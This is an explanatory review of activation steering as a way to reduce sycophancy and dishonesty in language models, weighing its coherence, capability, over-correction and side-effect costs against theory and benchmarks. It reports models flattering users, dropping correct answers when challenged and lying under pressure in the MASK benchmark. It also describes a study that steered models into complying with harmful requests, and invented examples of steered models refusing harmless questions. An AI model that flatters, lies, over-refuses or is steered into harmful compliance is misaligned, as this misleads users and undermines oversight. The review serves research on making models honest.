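# Capability and coherence costs of steering language models away from sycophancy and dishonesty

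## Steering vectors, sycophancy and dishonesty, and the costs at issue

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and reworks them layer by layer until it predicts the next word. Steering adds another list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations partway through. With a suitable vector, the model flatters its users less or answers more truthfully. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) report making a vector in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. But the model also uses the same activations for arithmetic, grammar and whatever else the reply needs, so the vector can affect those too.

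### Sycophancy and dishonesty

Dictionary definitions of sycophancy, several of which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects, center on insincere flattery of the powerful. AI researchers use the word more broadly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied it to any model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. In practice, this means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or candor. Studies of sycophancy often measure different behaviors.

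Many of them measure agreement on matters of opinion. For example, a user says he is a conservative Christian and asks whether churchgoing should be mandatory, and the model answers yes. One such reply is weak evidence of sycophancy, since the model might give everyone the same answer. Buchan (2026) suggests checking whether the model also agrees with the opposite stance, because agreeing with both would rule out a stable opinion.

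Other studies test whether a model gives up a correct answer when challenged. Sharma and colleagues let five AI assistants answer factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Changing an answer isn't always a fault, but this challenge contains no evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges lead models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. If the models were really rechecking their answers, they ought to correct some wrong ones too.

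Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, count praise as sycophantic when it exceeds what the user's contribution warrants, given the ability expected of that user. For example, it would be sycophantic to congratulate an engineer, but not a five-year-old, on a simple sum. By this measure, 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained excessive praise overall, with rates of 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry questions. A model can disagree with a user and still praise them excessively, so a steering vector that reduces agreement may not reduce excessive praise.

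Whether agreement is sycophantic can depend entirely on whether the user is right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees is being sycophantic. If the user had said 6, the same "yes" would be genuine agreement, which steering is not meant to remove. They count only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, to avoid recording ignorance as sycophancy.

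A model is dishonest when it states something that its other answers indicate it believes is false, or conceals something it was asked to disclose. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for such false statements in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first ask the model neutrally about a fact several times, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for a company with something to hide. They count the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief.

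That comparison does not depend on whether the model's answers are true. A model that always dates a battle to the wrong year, and repeats that year in the press statement, is mistaken but honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Their test does not cover omission, so a model that only withholds information passes.

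Sycophancy and dishonesty overlap when a model endorses a user's error that it would correct if asked neutrally. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (Nina Panickssery, 2023) calls this "dishonest sycophancy" and distinguishes it from "opinion sycophancy", where no correct answer exists. Sycophancy vectors are usually made from examples of opinion sycophancy. Panickssery first tested whether a vector made this way also works on facts.

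### How to build a steering vector

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. In Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, that vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_next = h + (what the layer computed from h)

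This running total is called the residual stream. Layers add to it and never replace it, so anything a researcher inserts at layer 13 remains in the sum that every later layer receives as input.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, finds a direction to insert by comparing pairs of texts:

1. Take a multiple-choice question with one sycophantic option. In a typical item, a PhD student at MIT introduces himself, says that private firms have too much influence over language-processing research, and asks whether the model agrees. Make two copies, one ending in the letter for "agree" and the other in the letter for "disagree".
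2. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. Call these h⁺ for the sycophantic copy and h⁻ for the other.
3. Subtract: h⁺ − h⁻. The copies differ only in their last letter, so most of what the two vectors have in common (the student, the topic, the format) cancels out.
4. Do the same for hundreds of questions and average the differences.

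In symbols, for N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Each difference also encodes the contrast between the letters A and B, which averaging cancels out if the sycophantic option is A about as often as it is B.

While the model writes its reply, CAA replaces h at the chosen layer with

h' = h + αv

for every token after the user's prompt. The number α is the steering coefficient. Since v points toward sycophancy, a negative α steers away from it. When a user proposed eating nothing but dessert, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with α = 2 at layer 13. With α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar and fat.

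The formula does not specify the layer or the coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with α = 1 and α = −1, kept the one with the largest effect, and then tried a range of coefficients at that layer. An operating point is the layer, coefficient and set of token positions that such a search selects. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token, as CAA does, while selective steering changes only tokens whose activations meet some condition. The vector v can also come from other sources, such as "role vectors" from a model playing a skeptic or a judge.

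### Relative dose

A steering coefficient means almost nothing by itself. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models of similar size, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, with vectors scaled to length 1. Their tuning procedure gave coefficients of about 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen. They attributed the tenfold gap to Qwen's smaller activations at the steered layer, and they set it by hand after observing where each model's output broke down.

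Two lengths are hidden in the coefficient. One is the length of v, which depends on the behavior, the layer and whether the researcher rescaled the vector. The other is the length of the residual stream that v joins, which differs between models and generally grows from layer to layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, removes both by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer, r:

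relative dose = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length, or norm, of v. Suppose the residual stream has a typical norm of 100, the steering vector has norm 10 and the coefficient is 2. The added vector then has norm 20, and the relative dose is 20/100 = 0.2. In a second model, with a residual norm of 1,000, the same vector needs a coefficient of 20 to reach the same dose. If the researcher first scales the vector to length 1, that coefficient becomes 200. All three numbers describe a push of the same relative size.

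The invented figures are not far from real ones. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), residual norms at the three steered layers ranged from about 244 to 391 and the norms of the steering directions from 33 to 59, so a coefficient of 1 on the raw vector gives a dose of roughly one seventh. A dose of 1 would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data used to derive the directions, and the paper predicted that it would produce degenerate text.

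Definitions of dose vary a little. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to each token's own norm, while Raj uses the layer's average. A larger problem is that many researchers don't report a dose at all. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) says that the convention is to report unnormalized coefficients. A finding that some coefficient was harmless therefore applies only to one vector at one layer of one model, unless someone supplies the missing norms. Even equal doses may have different effects, since directions differ in what they disturb, and Raj still had to search for a separate operating point for each model.

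### Four kinds of cost

In her first post, Panickssery made a vector from 5,000 pairs of opinion answers and applied it to the base version of Llama 2 7B, before any training as an assistant. Subtracting the vector improved the model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and adding it made them worse. For example, the model named Mozart as the composer of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" when the vector was added, but correctly called the tune traditional when it was subtracted. This was decent evidence that agreement on opinions and falsehood about facts share a direction, at least in that model.

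Her follow-up, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), tested the chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. Adding sycophancy again reduced factual accuracy, and at one layer steering produced the claim that 2 + 2 = 5 is "an absolute truth". Reducing sycophancy also occasionally produced factual errors, which Panickssery attributed to a general rise in disagreeableness. Coefficients above 50 tended to cause grammatical mistakes and repeated words at all but the latest layers. Her example of a failure, a reply denying that all positive numbers are positive, is weaker evidence than it looks because the unsteered model also got that question wrong.

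Later studies measure four kinds of damage. The replies that illustrate them here are invented, and each imagines a model steered away from sycophancy.

A steered model loses coherence when its text becomes less fluent or well formed, or starts repeating itself. For example, a model asked for comments on a poem might reply, "The poem is honest and the honest is the poem and the honest is the poem." In the experiments in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), automated coherence scores fell steadily as steering grew stronger.

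A capability cost is a loss of accuracy or answer quality on tasks unrelated to the steered behavior. For example, a model steered away from sycophancy might answer "Seventeen boxes of six make 96 eggs" when a user asks how many eggs are in 17 boxes of six. The answer is fluent but wrong (the correct number is 102), and the question doesn't involve sycophancy because the user expressed no opinion.

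Over-correction occurs when steering suppresses justified agreement or reassurance. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 6, and the model might reply, "I have to disagree. Many people believe that, but it isn't correct." Buchan found a version of this with a steering direction that made a model less willing to affirm that the earth is round.

A side effect is an unintended change in a behavior other than the one being steered. For example, steering might make a model quicker to refuse requests. A user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request." The reply is well formed and contains no factual error, and the user made no claim for the model to agree with.

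The boundary between capability and coherence costs is not sharp. A model that writes gibberish will also fail arithmetic problems, so a lower benchmark score may reflect a loss of coherence. It is easier still to miss a loss of coherence entirely, because many multiple-choice tests measure only the probability of a single answer letter, which can stay high while the model's longer replies become incoherent.

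### The usual tests

Panickssery's early evidence on text quality came mostly from reading sample outputs. A commenter on the second post thought the model's coherence and capabilities seemed intact, but asked for perplexity and MMLU results to be sure. Panickssery and her colleagues ran MMLU for the CAA paper and reported little effect. MMLU and a handful of other tests recur throughout the later literature.

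| Test | What it involves | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | Loss of general knowledge |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that need several steps of working | Loss of reasoning, since one slip can spoil the answer |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions and superstitions | Changes in factual accuracy, which people often mistake for honesty |
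| MASK | Comparison of a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers | Changes in the rate of lying |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended instructions, with a judge model comparing each answer to a reference model's | Loss of overall answer quality |
| Perplexity | How badly the model predicts a passage of ordinary text | Damage to basic command of language |
| Judge model | A second language model that scores replies against written criteria | Changes in coherence, sycophancy or other traits of free text |

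Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so higher is worse. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Open-ended tests rely mostly on judge models, which can make mistakes. When Panickssery had both Claude 2 and GPT-4 rate the truthfulness of steered answers, Claude 2 gave lower scores on average, but both judges' scores fell as she added sycophancy. Ren and colleagues checked their automated pipeline against hand labels and found 86.4% agreement. Raj hid from the judge which replies came from a steered model but did not compare its scores with human ratings. The difference between two conditions scored by the same judge is usually more trustworthy than the scores themselves, and scores from different judges are hard to compare.

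## What theory predicts about steering strength

A larger steering coefficient changes the target behavior more, but it also does more damage elsewhere. Most of the theory predicts that when the coefficient is near zero, the benefit grows in proportion to the coefficient and the damage in proportion to its square. In that range, a tenth of the coefficient would bring a tenth of the benefit and a hundredth of the damage, so smaller coefficients would give more benefit relative to damage.

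### Linear gain and quadratic loss

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on alignment and helpfulness in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They scale each steering vector to length 1 and add it at several layers with coefficient α. The vectors point toward the wanted behavior, so in their formulas a positive α would mean less sycophancy.

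They score behavior as the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one, a number B between −1 and +1. If B₀ is the score without steering, then

B(α) ≥ tanh(kα + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and is nearly straight in the middle. The constant k is larger when the push separates wanted from unwanted answers more cleanly.

A model turns the vector at its last layer into a score for each possible next token, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. In their proof, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering changes this vector in proportion to α, and that the change favors every wanted answer over every unwanted one by at least a fixed margin. The odds of a wanted answer then grow at least exponentially with α, and converting those odds into probabilities gives the S-curve.

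The straight part of the curve doesn't always begin at a coefficient of zero. The curve's initial slope is k(1 − B₀²), so it starts out about 25 times shallower for a model that gives the unwanted answer 99% of the time than for one that gives each answer half the time. The first model may hardly respond to small coefficients.

For the cost, Wolf and colleagues take the probability P that the model correctly answers a question unrelated to the steered behavior. With P₀ as the unsteered probability,

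P(α) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + c²α²/2))

Here c sets how fast the damage grows, and a, between 0 and 1, reflects how loose the bound is. The key assumption is that steering shifts the scores of the likely answers at random on unrelated questions. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering raises one score by x relative to the correct answer and lowers the other by x. Their combined weight goes from 2 to eˣ + e⁻ˣ, which is about 2 + x² for small x. The terms proportional to x cancel, leaving an x² increase in the weight of the wrong answers. At very large α the random shifts determine the answer, and accuracy on a four-choice test falls to 25%.

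The formula for P gives only an upper bound. Take a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, with a = 0.5 and c = 0.5, values in the range that Wolf and colleagues report. The bound starts at 75% and doesn't fall to 60% until α reaches 2.8. Below that, the inequality is compatible with either no loss or a severe one. It proves that strong steering reduces accuracy. The idea that weak steering reduces accuracy only slightly rests on the cancellation, which works on average over many questions but can fail for any one of them.

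### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that steering improves the target behavior by 10α points and costs 2α² points of general accuracy, and that a point of one is worth a point of the other:

net benefit = 10α − 2α²

At α = 1 the net benefit is 10 − 2 = 8. It peaks at 12.5 when α = 2.5 and returns to zero at α = 5, beyond which steering does more harm than good. A coefficient below the peak may be a better choice when the numbers are uncertain, since α = 1 gives 64% of the net benefit at α = 2.5 with only 16% of the damage.

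With a gain of bα and a loss of qα², the net benefit peaks at α = b/(2q). Doubling b, perhaps by finding a vector that separates the answers better, moves the peak to 5 and raises the maximum net benefit to 50. Doubling q moves the peak down to 1.25. For a user who gives each lost point of accuracy triple weight, the peak is at about 0.83. Because the real gain flattens as the S-curve nears its top, the peak comes at a lower α than it would if the gain were a straight line.

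A loss that is linear from the start would weaken this account the most. If steering subtracted another 4α points, the net benefit would peak at only 4.5, at α = 1.5, and vanish at α = 3. Over-correction could plausibly produce such a loss. When the user is right, a vector that discourages agreement pushes systematically against the correct answer, so its effects don't cancel out. The quadratic result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the question is unrelated to the steered behavior.

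### How strength changes word probabilities

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives exact formulas for a much simpler model. Its vocabulary divides into non-overlapping concepts, each context contains words from only one concept, and the model has learned its training data perfectly. The authors acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts. In this model, steering with a difference of averages, as in CAA, multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability in the positive examples minus its average in the negative ones.

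Suppose that a vector points toward flattery and that the next word can only be "brilliant" (M = 2), "good" (M = 1) or "the" (M = 0).

| α | "brilliant" | "good" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |

As the steering coefficient increases, "good" becomes more likely and then less likely, as "brilliant" takes over. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of nearly every token rises and then falls in this way, and that only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, so there is a range of coefficients where the concept is prominent but the vocabulary has not yet shrunk to a few words. Where a token peaks depends on the context, so no single coefficient is ideal for every prompt.

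Their formula for the total probability of the target concept is another tanh curve, in agreement with Wolf and colleagues. They measure damage by cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Near zero,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the words that the model was likely to say next, averaged over contexts. There is no linear term because training has already brought cross-entropy to its minimum, and at a minimum a small step in any direction makes almost no difference. Since this is an approximate equality, it supports the claim that small doses are cheap in a way that a ceiling can't. But it does so only for the kind of text that the model was trained to predict. A chat model isn't at its optimum for MMLU, so the argument gives no reason for a linear term to vanish there.

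The quadratic description of cross-entropy fails when steering strength is far from zero. A transformer normalizes the residual stream before computing its scores, so an enormous steering vector overwhelms the rest of the stream and the model gives the same next-word probabilities whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off instead of continuing to rise as a quadratic would. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the U-shape near zero and the plateau in tests on a million tokens of web text, with models ranging from a one-layer network to Qwen 3 8B.

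### Why equal pushes do unequal damage

This section has so far used the coefficient to measure the size of the push, but two vectors of the same length can do very different amounts of harm. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* for vectors added just before the model computes its word scores. They measure damage by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For small pushes, it equals half the variance of the changes in the scores, the same form as the cross-entropy result. A vector that raises every score by the same amount therefore does no damage, however long it is, while a vector of the same length that raises the scores of some likely words and lowers those of others can cause a lot.

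In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the least harmful push at earlier points in the network, where the effect on word scores is harder to calculate. They infer that the model relies on directions along which its ordinary activations are usually large, and that disturbing those directions will be harmful. If the average squared activation is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, their measure counts a push of length 1 as nine times as damaging along the first.

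Their method, COAST, replaces an activation h with a new activation x that solves

minimize (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d · x = s

Σ is a matrix of average products of activation entries, estimated from 100,000 tokens at each steered location. The vector h and the steering direction d also have length 1, and the method restores the activation's original length afterward. The condition d · x = s sets how closely the result must align with d. Many activations satisfy it, like the points on one line of latitude on a globe, and COAST moves along that line in small steps to find the one with the smallest penalty. If the penalty were the same in all directions, the result would match that of Slerp, an existing method that rotates h straight toward d.

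Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on six short benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal compliance, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% better than that of ActAdd, which simply adds a vector. It slowed generation by 0.9% to 4%. The comparison with Slerp is less impressive. These are averages over a range of steering strengths, with Slerp's result before COAST's:

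| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | Accuracy on six benchmarks (%) | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 / 52.1 | 66.0 / 65.7 | 67.7 / 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 / 54.8 | 60.1 / 60.4 | 60.3 / 62.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6 / 6.9 | 71.4 / 71.4 | 61.7 / 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 / 19.5 | 71.9 / 72.2 | 83.4 / 85.2 |

COAST did slightly better than Slerp on grade-school math in all four models, but their overall accuracy was nearly the same. Since Slerp ignores Σ, most of COAST's advantage over ActAdd probably comes from rotating activations without lengthening them, and little from accounting for the geometry of damage.

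Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy falls closely in line with increases in their damage measure in Qwen 2.5 14B (r below −0.9 on every benchmark). The points they compare come from the same methods at increasing strengths, so almost any quantity that grows with strength would correlate well, including the length of the steering vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between that length and KL divergence on unrelated prompts, across 27 groups of concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Length seems to account for most of the damage when it is free to vary, though direction surely matters too.

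### What the experiments tested

None of this work tested the theory by steering a model away from endorsing its users' mistakes. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B toward harmlessness and away from racism, steered its chat version the opposite way, and repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the cost on three MMLU subjects and on programming problems. On Llama 2, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn every behavior score from negative to positive, with a loss of accuracy they considered tolerable. The match with the peak in the invented example is a coincidence. Because they generated text deterministically, the model either refused or fulfilled each harmful request at a given coefficient. The curve for these requests is smooth because different requests flipped at different coefficients.

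Taimeskhanov and colleagues included sycophancy and lying among their 12 concepts, but their judge model counted a concept as present if the text contained any word linked to it, even in a meaningless sentence. Strong steering toward sycophancy made words such as "brilliant" and "impeccable" likely, and steering toward lying produced "absurd" and "thieves". These words are related to flattery and dishonesty, but a model can endorse a false claim without using any of them. The curves for lying were also less regular than those for easier concepts such as joy. Reducing sycophancy usually means using a vector in its negative direction. When the researchers steered strongly away from six concepts, including lying, the dominant words were unrelated to the concept.

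Researchers also disagree about what causes the damage. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute it mainly to activations leaving the region that the model encountered in training, so that later layers can't process them reliably. In their tests on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts, the ability to produce valid text stayed near its maximum in a narrow range around zero steering strength and then declined. That would fit either a safe zone with an edge or a parabola, which is nearly flat at the top, so the curves don't establish the cause. Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they changed the model's weights instead, which suggests that the trade-off isn't specific to steering.

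Even if the quadratic law is right, it doesn't give a safe coefficient, because the constants k and c depend on the model, the vector and the task, and are hard to estimate. Wolf and colleagues got values of k between 0.5 and 3 by fitting their curve to the behavior scores, but 0.1 to 0.4 by measuring the model's internal changes directly. For c, the fits gave 0.33 to 0.66 and direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4. The loss depends on c squared, so an estimate of c that is off by a factor of two moves the predicted peak by a factor of four.

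Useful doses may also be too large for approximations that assume small pushes. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used a formula based on a linear approximation to find the ideal combination of steering vectors. The formula returned coefficients with a combined size of about 3.4 million. When scaled down to a relative dose of about 0.15, the combination did no better than naive steering. The paper attributes this to the approximation losing accuracy at doses large enough to steer the model.

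Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest using the theory to narrow the search for a steering coefficient. The first step is to find the coefficient at which the output collapses onto a few words or no longer depends on the prompt. The second is to choose, below that limit, the coefficient that produces the most of the wanted behavior while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set cap. For sycophancy, a cap based on ordinary web text would probably miss over-correction, because such text contains few users asking whether they are right.

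## Benchmark accuracy under increasing steering strength

Panickssery and colleagues tested the CAA paper's sycophancy vector on MMLU at only two strengths, multipliers of 1 and −1. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance, but their results are less reassuring for reducing sycophancy.

### The first MMLU check

One experiment steered Llama 2 13B Chat at layer 14 and tested it on ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with each question cut down to two options. The average probability that the model gave to the right option was 0.63 without steering, 0.64 with the sycophancy vector added and 0.58 with it subtracted, so the loss came from steering away from sycophancy. The paper's table lists the multipliers in the order 0, +1, −1, which makes it easy to attribute the drop to the wrong direction.

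The unsteered model scored only 13 points above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options, and subtracting the vector removed 5 of those points. At the neighboring layer 13, the same multiplier lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56 across 50 questions.

With 570 questions, each score would have a margin of error of about four points if answers were marked right or wrong. The real margin is probably smaller, because probabilities vary less than right-or-wrong marks and the comparison appears to use the same questions throughout. The five-point drop is probably real, but the one-point rise could easily be noise. An average probability can also fall because a model becomes less confident, even if it still prefers the same answers.

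The difference between the two directions matters for the theory. A curve with a linear and a quadratic term fits the three scores exactly:

score = 0.63 + 0.03α − 0.02α²

At α = −1, the linear term accounts for three of the five lost points. The quadratic-loss theorem assumes that this term cancels out. Three noisy points aren't enough to test that assumption, but for six of the paper's seven behaviors, all except refusal, MMLU scores were lower when the vector was subtracted than when it was added.

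Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found something similar when they varied the strength of many steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. They measured side effects with benchmarks including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Side effects generally grew as the target behavior became stronger. But some weak interventions improved unrelated scores, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement, as expected from a linear term.

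A later repeat of the MMLU check tested only the steering direction that does little harm to accuracy. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) added a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B Chat in *PSA*, a study of steering with private data. The model scored 64.0, compared with 63.6 without steering.

Panickssery and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA on the 13B model. Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the score from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. With subtraction, scores rose from 0.73 to 0.84 on misinformation but fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on religion and from 0.85 to 0.81 on politics. At the same layer and multiplier, subtraction raised truthfulness by two points and lowered general knowledge by five. The two scores measure different things, and Panickssery and colleagues called the TruthfulQA effect small.

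### A "sweet spot" in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covered a much wider range of strengths. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, and tried nine steering factors between −20 and 20. A feature is a direction that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learned from the model's activations, and it tends to respond to a recognizable topic.

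Accuracy on MMLU was highest, and fairly level, at steering strengths between −5 and 5. It dropped sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model became unusable. PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge, gave similar results. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features.

It is unclear how level the stretch is. Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which made the curves fluctuate, especially near zero, where the fluctuations could hide a loss of a point or two. The researchers also steered the user's question along with the model's reply, which they warned may have changed how the model processed the question.

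Steering could also change a model's behavior considerably without changing its MMLU score. Within the sweet spot, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories that Anthropic tested, and the multiple perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy on the bias benchmark.

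### Steering within a loss budget

Neither study set a limit on acceptable damage before choosing how hard to steer. Raj did, with CAA on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The seven behaviors were the same as in the CAA paper: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AIs. For each behavior, Raj followed four steps:

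1. Build a vector at every layer from one set of questions. For sycophancy, this set had 900.
2. Choose the layer where steering moves the behavior most, counting both directions, on a second set of questions. Capability plays no part in this choice.
3. At that layer, test coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). Keep the coefficient that changes the behavior most without exceeding a loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of them. If no coefficient qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
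4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then test them on new questions for both behavior and capability.

The last step guards against settings that look good only because they were picked from many candidates. A setting passed if it still moved the behavior in the right direction and stayed within its budget on all three benchmarks. Four models, seven behaviors and two directions gave 56 cases for each budget.

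| Loss budget | Cases with a usable coefficient | Survived on new questions | Survival rate | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The 1% budget left no usable steering in 32 of the 56 cases. The survival rate excludes those cases, so it makes this budget look better than it was. Raising the budget from 1% to 3% more than quadrupled the number of surviving settings, but raising it to 5% added only three more.

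At the 1% capability budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings still moved the behavior on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget. Across all budgets, the 109 distinct settings had an average effect of 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones. A vector's effect on multiple-choice behavior is evidently quite predictable, more so than the capability loss it causes.

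The results also differed by model. At 1%, four of Mistral's five nonzero settings survived, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3%, Mistral did worst of the four models, with 8 of 14 settings surviving, and Qwen did best, with 12.

### Why a 1% budget is so hard to meet

Raj applied each budget to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval rather than to the measured loss, so a setting passed only if a loss larger than the budget was statistically unlikely. This is a sensible precaution, but with a 1% budget it can rule out vectors that do no harm.

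Suppose a steering vector changes a model's answers on 4% of 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The measured accuracy loss is zero, but the confidence interval extends about one point either side, so the vector narrowly fails a 1% budget for accuracy loss. Under a 3% budget, a vector that changed the same number of answers could pass with a measured loss of nearly two points.

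The setting then has to pass again on new questions. If this vector's true effect were zero, it would have roughly a 50% chance of passing each benchmark, and about a one-in-eight chance of passing all three if the results were independent. The survival of only nine out of 24 is therefore weak evidence that the other 15 did damage. Raj also warns that low survival at 1% may reflect conservative bounds as well as real losses. Testing a 1% budget properly would take several times as many questions.

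### Random vectors and related behaviors

A vector might change a behavior just by disturbing the model. To check, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with 20 controls of each of three kinds: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disrupt predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The average effect of all three kinds was close to zero, compared with 12.4 points for the real vectors.

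The shuffled-label controls were the hardest to beat, with the real vector exceeding their 97.5th percentile in 72.5% of settings. Shuffling leaves some of the behavior in the vector because the flipped and unflipped pairs rarely cancel exactly, and rescaling the vector to full length magnifies what remains.

These controls compared changes in behavior, so they show that the benefit depends on the vector's direction. They do not show whether a random vector of the same length would reduce benchmark accuracy as much.

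Raj also asked whether the angle between two vectors predicts how steering one behavior affects another. At a relative dose of 0.2, vectors that pointed in similar directions had a weak tendency to shift each other's behaviors the same way (a rank correlation of 0.29), and the angle barely predicted the size of the effect (0.04). Spillover was largest about 42% of the way through the network, averaging 3.6 points, against 0.6 to 1.6 at the other depths tested. Mistral's best layer for steering sycophancy is at that depth and Llama 2's is just before it, so a layer that works well for steering may also produce larger side effects.

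### What the protected benchmarks missed

Raj ran the frozen 3% settings on two tests not used to choose them. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by 6.63% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points, more than three times the loss the budget allowed on the protected benchmarks.

The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so each question is worth 1.6 percentage points. Confidence intervals supported a decrease in 14 of the 56 conditions. Chance would produce one or two if steering did no harm, so steering very likely caused some loss. The size of that loss is uncertain, especially because every condition used the same 64 questions. The average also covers seven behaviors and both steering directions, so it doesn't estimate how much accuracy is lost by reducing sycophancy.

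Larger doses did more damage. Relative dose had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss on WikiText-2 and 0.57 with the loss on GSM8K.

Small errors also accumulate over a long solution. In an invented example where each problem has eight steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves about 92% of the problems. If steering lowers the rate per step to 97.5%, the model solves about 82%. The loss of 1.5 points per step is small enough for Raj's 3% budget, but it reduces the share of problems solved by more than 10 points.

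The other likely reason is that multiple-choice tests barely expose the model to steering. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered only the last token position at each generation step. MMLU needs only one step per question, so the vector was applied once, and accuracy stayed flat no matter how large the coefficient was. When they steered every prompt position as a control, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. For this reason, they replaced MMLU with GSM8K as their main test.

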